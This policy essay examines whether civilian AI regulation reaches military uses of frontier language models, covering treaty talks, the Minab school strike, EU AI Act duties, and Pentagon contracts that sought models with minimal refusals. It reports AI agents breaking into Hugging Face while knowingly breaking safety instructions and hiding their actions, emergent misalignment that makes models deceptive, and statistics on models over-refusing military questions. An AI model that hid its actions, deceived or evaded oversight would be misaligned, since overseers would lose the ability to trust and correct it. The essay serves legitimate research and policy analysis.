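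By 2025, most states had accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but they disagreed about its legal status. Bruun and colleagues report that Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that existing law implies such control, while the United States called it useful guidance and not a legal requirement. This matters for the defence of the exclusion because, if the United States is right, the law that supposedly suits military AI better does not require human control as such.

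The mandate ended without a treaty negotiation. In September 2026, the experts adopted a report that *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes as heavily watered down. The CCW's review conference met in Geneva that November to decide what to do next. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support, but every decision needed consensus.

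According to Løvold, who favours binding rules, at about two in the morning on 21 November delegates were still considering a text to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed. States finally decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal force. Russia and the United States can each veto any later move to make it binding.

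Even the treaty that most states wanted would have dealt mainly with the use of force, by limiting which weapons armies may use and setting how much control people must keep over them. Developers might have had to design some weapons differently, but a rule on human control would not specify how they should test a general-purpose model for deception before selling it to an army.

### Summits and leaders' statements

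The same is true of most of the softer agreements. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the third, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a non-binding set of principles, but the United States and China did not.

An expert commission that the first summit set up came closer to covering the model. Its September 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, offers guidance to industry as well as to states and armed forces, and covers AI systems from design onwards. According to the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, which provides the commission's secretariat, the UN's disarmament chief singled out the report's red lines when it was presented at the UN. These would bar AI from selecting and engaging targets autonomously and keep it out of nuclear decision-making. The American commissioner Michael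 Horowitz argued that the report connects civilian conversations about AI safety with military ones about applications. However, no army has to follow the report's recommendations.

Governments seem to prefer rules about use. In 2025, the UN Secretary-General summarised states' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. Many states wanted rules based on how armies apply AI "rather than on the technology itself", according to Bruun and colleagues, though they also called for guardrails and attention to design and procurement. Only 31 states submitted views, compared with 73 for a similar exercise on autonomous weapons the year before, which suggests that many governments have not yet worked out a position on other military AI.

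Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contains that agreement. The agreement would be significant if both armies kept to it, but it concerns who makes a decision, and an officer who is fully involved can still rely on a model that gives bad advice.

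Armed forces have their own rules, and the rules on attacks are much more relevant to war than anything in civilian AI law. But these rules don't replace safety rules for general-purpose models. The only ones that require examining software, in weapons reviews and the US directive, apply when the software is in a weapon, and armed forces mostly use language models for other things.

### The Minab strike

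On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while The Intercept (2026) reported at least 175. The strike is a hard test for the claim that military rules are good enough, but only some of the commentary on it concerns AI, and only part of that is supported by evidence.

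US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven also worked out which unit was best placed to strike a target. Anthropic's Claude, a frontier model that civilians also use, scanned and summarised documents as part of the system.

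The best-supported explanation for the strike is old data. The Intercept reported that US military investigators blamed a "targeting error" in their preliminary findings. US forces had mistaken the school for part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. One official said that another defence agency had supplied the long-outdated coordinates.

Later reporting explains how the error could have survived for so long. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but nobody had connected the tool to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. People reviewed the building several times without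 updating the record. Three sources also told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Software therefore played a part, but it was an old database and a note-taking tool that did not share information. Even this account depends largely on anonymous officials. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the strike.

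There is no public evidence that an AI model chose the school. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators looked into whether AI was to blame, and that Claude does not directly create targets. The Decoder, by contrast, writes that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account includes the school among the AI's suggestions. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the base was probably on a target list that analysts had compiled over decades, and that people would have reviewed it again one or two days before the strike.

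Other writers put more of the blame on AI. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues say the likely cause was Maven's processing of stale data, and that humans deferred to the system. O'Connor mentions media reports, based on US officials, that cite over-reliance on AI alongside outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. The pace of the campaign may plausibly have left people too little time to check. But a wrong entry in the database could have misled reviewers with or without Maven, and nobody has published evidence of how reviewers used it in this case. The opposite claim, that more AI would have prevented the strike, is also conjecture. Image-comparison software might have detected the school's new walls and separate entrance, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for that check.

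The strike supports the defenders on one point, because international humanitarian law has a rule that closely fits this failure, the duty to take all feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take them. In September, a UN fact-finding mission went further and said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

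Civilian AI law would have added little. A model that passes every safety test can still accurately summarise an out-of-date record. The closest civilian rule is probably the AI Act's requirement that organisations using high-risk systems ensure the input data they control are relevant. But a database that people fill in by hand is probably not an AI system.

The strike is much stronger evidence against the idea that military rules work well in practice. The military had a duty to check targets and an optional procedure for vetting the underlying intelligence, but it is still unclear whether anyone used that procedure. The military has investigated itself and kept the results secret. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for AI tools with features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". If Lewis is right,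 better procurement requirements would protect people near a target more than applying civilian model rules to the military would.

### What a civilian panel can still study

Excluding military uses does not stop civilian bodies from studying faults that military models may share. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. That September, the UN's scientific panel, whose mandate covers only the non-military domain, made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief.

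According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel found that three conditions for losing control of an AI had come together in a real system: the agents had a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Basic security failures were the most immediate lesson, but the panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it doubted that today's safeguards would still work once agents can understand and plan around them.

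None of this depends on who buys the agent. An army whose agent learned in training to conceal its actions has the same problem as a bank with such an agent. The army's engineers can also read the brief, which is a point in favour of those who defend the exclusion.

Panel member Qinghua Lu called for assurance that covers "both the AI itself and the system around it". In an army, that system includes a classified network, the officers who supervise the agent and the software that monitors it, all outside the panel's mandate.

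## The case that civilian rules reach the military through the shared model

Developers test, document and secure a frontier model before most customers use it. If the law sets standards for that work, an army that buys the model also benefits. On this view, developers must still follow civilian rules even though the military exclusion exempts the army. The exclusion would then do less damage than critics fear, though armies would not gain as much freedom as its defenders want.

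The view relies on armed forces adapting commercial models instead of building their own, which Khlaaf and colleagues treat as a danger. According to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), useful AI typically starts with commercial providers and reaches military systems later. The more armies depend on those providers, the more the providers' civilian duties matter.

### Markets, courts and costs

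Cheverton, a fellow at the Atlantic Council who spent fifteen years in the UK's Ministry of Defence, compared AI rules in the United States, China, the EU, Britain, Singapore and international bodies. Defence officials have mostly stayed out of debates about civilian AI rules, apparently because they expect exemptions to shield them from those rules. Cheverton thinks they are wrong, because the boundaries of an exemption are "porous" at best when a technology has both civilian and military uses.

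Civilian rules could affect defence by changing the AI capabilities that armies can buy. Rules on general-purpose AI could do this even where military uses are exempt. Competition authorities could break up a major supplier. Privacy and copyright law could limit the data available for training, and regulation could influence which problems skilled AI workers want to work on.

Civilian rules can also reach the military through the courts. The law of armed conflict covers military operations, but Cheverton expects civilian law to matter elsewhere, for instance when judges decide who is liable under a contract or what the state may do in domestic counterterrorism.

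The last way civilian rules reach the military is through cost, because somebody in the supply chain has to pay for complicated compliance and for standards that differ between countries. Registration can also create security risks. A public register that leaves out every military model could still list the commercial models they are built on, which would help a hostile state that gained access to the register.

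Cheverton mostly treats this influence as a burden. The report's stated aim is to find where porous exemptions "might have a negative impact" on defence, so a rule that stopped an army from buying a dangerous capability could count as a loss. The report is useful evidence for the shared-model view because Cheverton has no wish to see civilian rules constrain armies.

However, Cheverton welcomes some civilian influence, and argues that defence ministries should support civilian technical standards and tools for risk assessment and safety now. Adopting these is cheaper than inventing new ones, and military and civilian aircraft may share airspace. Cheverton also wants ministries to get involved early in rulemaking on generative AI, police use of AI and data sharing between allies, and to monitor rules on registration, data protection, copyright, competition and liability.

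This advice complicates the view it seems to support. If ministries lobby over the rules for general-purpose AI, military needs could weaken those rules before they reach the military. Civilian standards would still apply to the shared model, but they would be lower.

PrimerAI, which sells AI software to defence and intelligence agencies, sponsored the report. The Atlantic Council says donors do not determine its conclusions, but such a company gains from cheaper compliance, which is a reason for some caution about the burdens the report describes. A bigger limitation is that the analysis is about what could happen. The report came out in June 2025, two months before the EU's duties for model providers began to apply, so it could not show whether those duties changed what any ministry bought.

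### What the EU requires of a model's provider

These duties currently matter more than the EU AI Act's better-known rules on high-risk systems. According to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), legislators have postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025.

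The European Commission explains these rules in its published answers to questions about the Act. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build systems on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft and test them, including with deliberate attacks.

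Only the provider has these duties. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. "Placing on the market" means the first commercial supply, whether paid or free. A ministry that only buys a licence is not a provider.

A provider that sells the same model to the public and a ministry almost certainly keeps all its duties, because the military exclusion names only AI systems. The European Commission's answers support this reading, since they describe a model as a component of a system and not as a system.

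Incident reporting rules could fail to reach military uses of the model. The European Commission interprets a serious incident broadly, to include a model malfunction that indirectly leads to serious harm, and mentions no exception for military users. But a provider cannot report a failure on a classified network unless someone tells it about the failure. A government could also invoke the EU AI Act's national security clause to block a report.

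The Act's text doesn't settle whether the duties cover a version that the provider adapts for a ministry, but the Commission's interpretation suggests that they do. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), issued shortly before the duties took effect, treat every version that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as legally the same model. (Pre-training is the first and usually most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.) Under this interpretation, a company that fine-tunes its public model for a defence ministry still has the same model in law, and should include the ministry's version when it assesses risks.

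This interpretation may not last. The European Commission says it holds "for now", because nobody has found a good way to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the Commission changed its position on several points between its working paper and the final guidelines, and that more changes are likely. The interpretation can also delay the duties, because providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and a newer release from the same pre-training run may get the same extension.

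The duties are much weaker when somebody else adapts the model. If a defence contractor modifies it, the European Commission treats the contractor as a new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Suppose training the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations. The contractor would normally become a provider only if it used more than 10^25 operations to modify the model, and fine-tuning a model to refuse fewer requests takes a tiny fraction of that. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat the contractor as a provider if it decided that removing safeguards had significantly raised the systemic risk. Otherwise, the original provider would remain responsible for the original model, but nobody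 would have a provider's duties for the modified one.

The hardest case is **a model made only for defence**. A company that sells such a model to an EU ministry seems to be placing it on the EU market. Read literally, the Act would require the company to document and test the model while exempting the targeting software built around it. Selling the model only as part of finished software might not avoid these duties, because the European Commission says using a model internally counts as placing it on the market if the model is essential to a product for others.

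Legislators may have left models out of the exclusion by accident. Ho-Dac (2024), in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)*, notes that they added the category of general-purpose models at the end of the negotiations, as generative AI spread among the public. But they did include models in the exclusions for research and testing.

A court would probably exempt the company from the duties, because the official reasons for excluding military systems apply equally to military models. But that conclusion relies on the exclusion's purpose, not its wording. A ministry that trains a model for its own military use is an easier case. It probably has no provider duties, since it does not supply the model commercially.

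Commentators have said more about systems than about models. When the Act was a draft, ECNL (2022) asked whether it would cover systems that private firms built on their own initiative to sell only to armies. The final text settled that question for systems but not for models. Ho-Dac thinks the Act will still affect defence through mixed-use systems, such as those in drones, and perhaps by influencing Europe's approach to autonomous weapons.

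The European Commission has not said how the model duties work when the customer is a ministry. Its guidance on the military exclusion, in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), deals with systems. It gives the example of a company that sells both police forces and national security agencies software for recognising people at a distance. Under the Act's rule for dual-use systems, the agencies get a product built to civilian standards but don't have to follow the civilian rules on its use. The shared-model view predicts the same outcome for models.

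### How EU courts limit national security exceptions

In Europe, the route with the clearest precedents is through the courts. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice considered French and Belgian rules requiring telecoms companies to keep data about their customers' communications, partly for security purposes. The court held that EU law applied because the state had imposed duties on private companies. On Verfassungsblog's reading of the judgment, the national security exception covers only what the state does itself, without involving private firms.

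The court also defined national security in that case as protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, including against activities that could seriously destabilise the country, such as terrorism. A threat to national security must be more serious and specific than the general risk of crime or disorder.

*Privacy International*, decided on the same day, concerned bulk data that telecoms companies had to hand over to British security agencies. The court held that a government cannot make EU law inapplicable just by saying that a measure protects national security. Later judgments held that national security does not cover road safety (*Latvijas Republikas Saeima*, 2021) or the organisation of the courts (*Commission v Poland*, 2023). An earlier judgment, also called *Commission v Poland*, held that governments must interpret security exceptions to EU law strictly.

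The clearest consequence concerns personal data. According to Verfassungsblog, EU data protection law still applies to a national security AI system if private companies originally collected the data, even when the AI Act does not apply. Private companies gather the training data for frontier models, so selling a finished model to an intelligence agency does not exempt the company's earlier handling of that data from the law.

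It is less clear whether the judgments also limit the AI Act's exclusion. Verfassungsblog argues that the exclusion arguably conflicts with the judgments because it covers private firms working for the state, and that the court's case law ranks above the Act. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, conclude more modestly from *La Quadrature du Net* that the EU treaties did not require legislators to exempt national security.

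The modest conclusion is more convincing. The court was deciding how far existing EU laws applied. It did not say that legislators must regulate everything private firms do for security services. If legislators could cover those firms, they could probably also exclude them. By the same reasoning, Cheverton's claim that the Act "could never" apply directly to military AI is too broad, at least for the companies that supply armies.

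The judgments also help more with intelligence agencies than with armies, because they define national security but not "military" or "defence", which the Act lists as separate purposes. A government that stretched "national security" to cover border control would risk losing in court. The law is much less settled on whether a government could call its payroll software a defence system.

### When the army gets different safeguards

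Civilian rules reach the military through a shared model only if the military buys the same model with the same safeguards. Verfassungsblog gives an economic reason to expect this: building separate AI systems just for national security may not be profitable. This argument is persuasive for training a frontier model from scratch, which is very expensive. But a company can give an army different safeguards at little cost by rewriting the usage terms, switching off a filter or fine-tuning the existing model to refuse less.

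Suppose a developer finds that its model gives useful help with making a pathogen. If the developer removes the relevant material from the training data and retrains the model, every customer, including the army, gets a model that knows less about pathogens. If the developer puts a filter in front of the model instead, the public is protected, but the army may be able to have the filter removed.

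The European Commission interprets "the same model" broadly, which helps somewhat because a provider should also assess the version without the filter. But the duty concerns systemic risks at EU level, and a company could argue that a model on a closed network, available only to vetted staff, poses little such risk. This argument is fair for misuse by the public but much weaker for a fault such as hiding mistakes, which could be just as dangerous on a closed network.

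EU law has even less influence when the buyer is the Pentagon. A special version supplied only in the United States is not on the EU market, so European duties affect it mainly through what it inherits from the public model, and that depends on the company selling the public model in Europe. Cheverton notes that EU privacy law has changed how companies behave worldwide, but also that Apple withheld some AI features from European users.

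Armies do ask for different terms. Besliu reports that the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to remove safeguards that prevent the use of its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Khlaaf and colleagues suggest insulating military AI from commercial models, which would go further and cut the connection between the two entirely.

The EU AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks but gives them considerable freedom in how they do it. A developer that hopes to sell to armies therefore has a reason to prefer safeguards it can later switch off.

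## Whether a model keeps its safeguards in military service

Model safeguards come in four main layers, and only training is part of the model itself. How easily a company can switch off a safeguard for one customer depends on which layer it is in.

Training sets the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, including which requests it refuses. Filters are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers, and block some of them. Usage terms are the conditions a customer accepts. Monitoring means the supplier watches for misuse and acts on it, for instance by closing an account.

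Refusal training is stored in a model's weights, so it comes with every copy. The supplier has to set up the other safeguards again for each deployment, which is harder on a classified network because the supplier's ordinary servers aren't connected to it.

| Layer | In the weights? | How it can differ for an army | On a classified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes | The supplier trains a variant | Comes with the model |
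| Filters | No | The supplier changes or omits them | Work only if someone runs them there |
| Usage terms | No | The two sides negotiate them | Still apply, but outsiders cannot check |
| Monitoring | No | The contract allows more or less of it | Needs cleared staff or access to records |

### What the 2025 contracts asked for

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out several steps of a task by itself. According to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025), the Pentagon did not say which missions these would support. It also said little about testing. Jack Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, told DefenseScoop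 that officials should have plainly acknowledged working with the four companies to understand how they tested their models.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (September 2026) disclosed much more. The outlet had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

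Under the contracts, the Pentagon could give the companies test data for military uses and brief them on missions and threats. In return, the companies would report on how their models performed, join simulated crises and forecast the risks of future models. Khlaaf told The Intercept that the forecasting was a conflict of interest because it let companies judge the dangers of their own products. The Pentagon hoped the exchange would lead to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

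Among the released papers, only later documents about OpenAI contain a request for weaker safeguards. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes an expanded version of the company's contract, labelled P00003. This version requires OpenAI, among other things, to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

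OpenAI says it never agreed to the wording. It says the Pentagon proposed it in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the final contract left it out. The Pentagon says the phrase is not in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which does not rule out an earlier one.

There are reasons to doubt that the disputed document was a draft. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received carried a draft label. Both sides also signed a separate paper, dated 6 February 2026, to say that OpenAI accepted the contents of P00003. A government lawyer first confirmed that the disputed document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that the document was not the final version. But two versions could have had the same number, and neither side has published the final text. The next version, from 27 February, keeps the heading about mission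 models, but the government has redacted everything under it.

The request itself is well established, since even OpenAI said in its denial that the Pentagon proposed the wording. There is no public evidence of what OpenAI delivered, and it is unclear whether OpenAI agreed to the request or what "minimal" meant. Khlaaf reads it as "little or no safeguards", but a buyer might also use the phrase to ask for fewer mistaken refusals of lawful requests.

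### Government variants and exceptions

In OpenAI's own account, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the February deal keeps all four layers. The company runs the model in the cloud, operates and updates its own filters, and keeps security-cleared engineers and safety researchers involved. It says it does not supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. The contract allows any lawful use but adds limits on domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons.

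If this is accurate, a classified network need not remove the supplier's filters or monitoring. However, a variant that refuses much less than the public model could still satisfy the assurance about safety training. The Intercept (2026) noted in March that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract, so outsiders could not verify its claims. The documents released in September did not settle the matter, because the government redacted the whole section on "System Oversight". The documents on Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those on their classified deployments.

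OpenAI also says that other AI companies have reduced or removed guardrails for national security customers and rely mainly on usage policies. OpenAI competes with these companies, so its claim needs some caution, but Anthropic has said something similar about itself. *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (June 2025) announced a family of government variants and listed fewer refusals when handling classified material among their advantages. This is the clearest public case of a supplier giving government customers models that refuse differently, though Anthropic gave no figures.

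Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) sets out how Claude should behave and is used in training, but it covers only the company's general-access models. Reason, citing The Verge, writes that the government models have "looser guardrails" and that Anthropic has not published their modified constitutions. xAI announced a product line called Grok for Government after its 2025 contract. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute told Reason that he worries more about xAI than about Anthropic because xAI has published so little about its models' values.

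Usage terms are even easier to change. In 2024 Anthropic announced that selected government agencies could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, as an exception to its normal policy. OpenAI dropped its general ban on "military and warfare" uses the same year. While that ban was still in force, according to TechRadar, the Pentagon could use OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which had a licence to the technology and its own usage terms.

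On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified systems: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic, by then in dispute with the Pentagon over contract limits, was not among them. In a letter that July, US senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the department had released no meaningful information about guardrails in the contracts. She had raised similar concerns in March (Warren, 2026).

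Suppliers may know little about how armed forces use their models. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in the Minab school strike, he did not know.

### How often models refuse military questions

Armed forces have a practical reason to ask for variants, since public models turn down many questions that soldiers legitimately ask. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, measured this with 221 questions written by US Army veterans, one of them with 20 years in the special forces. The veterans chose realistic, common questions that a model was likely to refuse. The researchers put them to 31 public models and had another model sort the responses that contained typical refusal phrases. These are some of the results, in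 per cent:

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 54.6 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT 4.1 | 12.5 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

FitzGerald and colleagues think filters outside the model probably caused the blank responses, and note that a supplier can change such filters far more easily than the model's core behaviour. If they are right, filters account for about one in eight of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's responses, and the model's training accounts for most of its other failures to answer.

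The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models, so they have an interest in showing that public models refuse too much. They kept their questions private and chose ones that models were likely to refuse, so the results don't measure how often a soldier would meet a refusal in normal work. On 1,500 machine-written variations of the questions, GPT 5.2 answered 15.9% and DeepSeek R1 86.7%. The rankings were similar, but nearly every model answered a larger share of the variations than of the originals, which suggests that wording strongly affects whether a model answers.

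*ARMOR 2025* produced almost the opposite result. Its 519 multiple-choice questions ask what military rules require, for example when an attack that will kill civilians is lawful. No model refused more than 1.7% of them, and accuracy ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. The researchers had removed violent wording by hand to avoid triggering refusals. They also counted any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal, so some refusals may have been badly formatted answers.

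The two results are consistent because models readily discuss the rules of war but often refuse practical help with fighting. An army therefore has little need for a special variant to get legal advice, but it may find the public model nearly useless for help with weapons or terrorist tactics.

Adapting a model to military work does not necessarily make it more willing to answer, either. EdgeRunner's military version of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, refused 96.7% of the veterans' questions, compared with 97.0% for the original. A company has to reduce refusals deliberately, so the wording of a contract matters.

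### Whether narrow training changes conduct elsewhere

Experiments on *emergent misalignment* suggest that a supplier may not always be able to train a model to refuse fewer military questions without changing its other behaviour. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. In the original experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then recommended violence and spoke in favour of wiping out humanity in conversations that had nothing to do with programming.

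*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* offers a partial explanation. Models can learn to behave badly in only one area, but a general change is more stable and more efficient to learn. Experts surveyed in advance failed to predict the effect.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) warn that a defence ministry that trains a model to avoid excessive refusals could inadvertently end up with one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. Their experiments did not test that case. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, trained matching copies on secure code, and compared how each pair completed 240 neutral sentences. When one sentence began with what the speaker would do after a betrayal, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described an armed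 revenge.

GPT-4o showed the effect clearly, with deception up by 23.1 percentage points. But only 2 of the 12 open models showed it in both of their training runs, and those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters. The effect tended to appear late in training, after the model had mostly learned the task. In five of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein could stop training early enough to avoid it and still keep at least 90% of the new skill.

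This is fairly reassuring for anyone adapting a model, but it did not hold for every subject. When the researchers trained on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became more misaligned, and stopping early never avoided this while keeping 90% of the skill. They think the models got worse because dangerous medical advice is much closer than insecure code to the harms they were testing for. By that logic, help with targeting might be even closer to those harms.

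The widest comparison so far comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open models on 13 narrow datasets, which gave 104 adapted models, and tested each one for eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of its training. They measured each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

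Here r is the rate of bad behaviour before training and r′ is the rate afterwards. If a model's deceptive answers rose from 50% to 71%, Δ would be 0.42, because the increase of 21 percentage points is 42% of the largest possible increase, 50 points.

Averaged over all datasets and behaviours, Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models, Qwen and Gemma-4-31B, had the lowest averages. Qwen's result may only mean that the training method worked poorly on its unusual design. Gemma averaged only 0.079 but scored 0.425 for deception. Deception increased in all eight models, though only very slightly in Qwen, and changed more than any other behaviour on nine of the 13 datasets. A ministry that checked only a model's overall score could easily miss this increase.

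Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with size, which seems to contradict the 200-billion-parameter threshold. But their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they could not test that threshold. Several of their datasets also contained harmful advice, which affected small models in the other study too. Training content probably matters at least as much as model size. Both studies relied on AI models to score the answers, and Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once.

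The control runs may be the most relevant result for armies. For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same questions with good answers, and these models showed almost no increase in bad behaviour. Training a model to answer a medic's question about blast wounds correctly looks much more like these controls than like training it on insecure code. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on training a model to help deceive an enemy or choose whom to kill. That case is harder to classify because the answers may be lawful and correct, but the content is about causing harm.

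Suppliers can take precautions while training a model on a narrow task. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares five such precautions. The best overall was mixing in general training examples, chosen by how differently aligned and misaligned models respond to them.

CNAS explains why an army should care about such side effects even if it wants fewer refusals. An unreliable model usually improves as it becomes more capable, but a misaligned one may only get better at pursuing the wrong goal. A misaligned model can also pass its tests and later fail in conditions they did not cover, which are common in war. CNAS adds that military work calls for secrecy, deception and rule-breaking in authorised settings "without those behaviors bleeding into unauthorized ones". It concedes that little research has examined whether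 military settings make models more likely to misbehave.

CNAS recommends that agencies run exercises that assume the model is working against its operators, and that they buy from at least two independent developers. It also wants ways to verify how a developer trained a model, because tests of the finished model may miss faults introduced in training. All three measures would help with a government variant whose training the public cannot examine.

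### Whether a laxer variant can affect the public model

When a company fine-tunes a separate set of weights for an army, the public model does not change. Any influence can only come through the next model, which could plausibly happen in a few ways.

Feedback from military testing is one way that military work could affect a company's public models. Under the 2025 contracts, the Pentagon could share test data and briefings with the companies "to inform development / release of technologies". If those tests count every refusal as a failure, as *ARMOR 2025* does, a company that wants to score well has a reason to train its next general model to refuse less. The same feedback could also improve the public model, for example by making it more accurate on the law of war.

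Another is distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work showing that misalignment can spread this way. CNAS also worries that a fault in one model could carry over into later ones, because AI models now produce training data, write training code and help to evaluate their successors. A military variant could pass on a fault in either of these ways only if its supplier used it to develop other models. That seems unlikely for a model on a classified network, because its outputs would normally have to stay there.

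Military service would most plausibly weaken public safeguards if a company, to avoid maintaining two models, trained a single model that refuses little and put filters in front of it for the public. Public users would then have one layer of protection instead of two. This could happen without any transfer from a separate military variant.

There is no public evidence that any of this has happened. The refusal figures allow a rough check, because OpenAI released GPT 4.1 before its July 2025 contract and GPT 5.2 after it. GPT 4.1 refused 87.3% of the veterans' questions, and GPT 5.2 refused 95.2%. The refusal rate for Google's Flash models barely changed, going from 56.9% to 54.6%. The results so far count against the idea that military work has made public models more permissive, but only weakly, because successive models differ in many ways and a few months may be too short for a contract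 to affect training.

### Licences that ban military use

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Once someone runs the model on their own computers, the developer cannot filter or monitor its use. The only safeguards left are the licence and the model's training, which users can alter by retraining it.

Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the Chinese army's leading research academy, had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta said this use was unauthorised, but had no practical way to prevent it. A few days later, Meta announced an exception to the ban for US defence agencies and their contractors.

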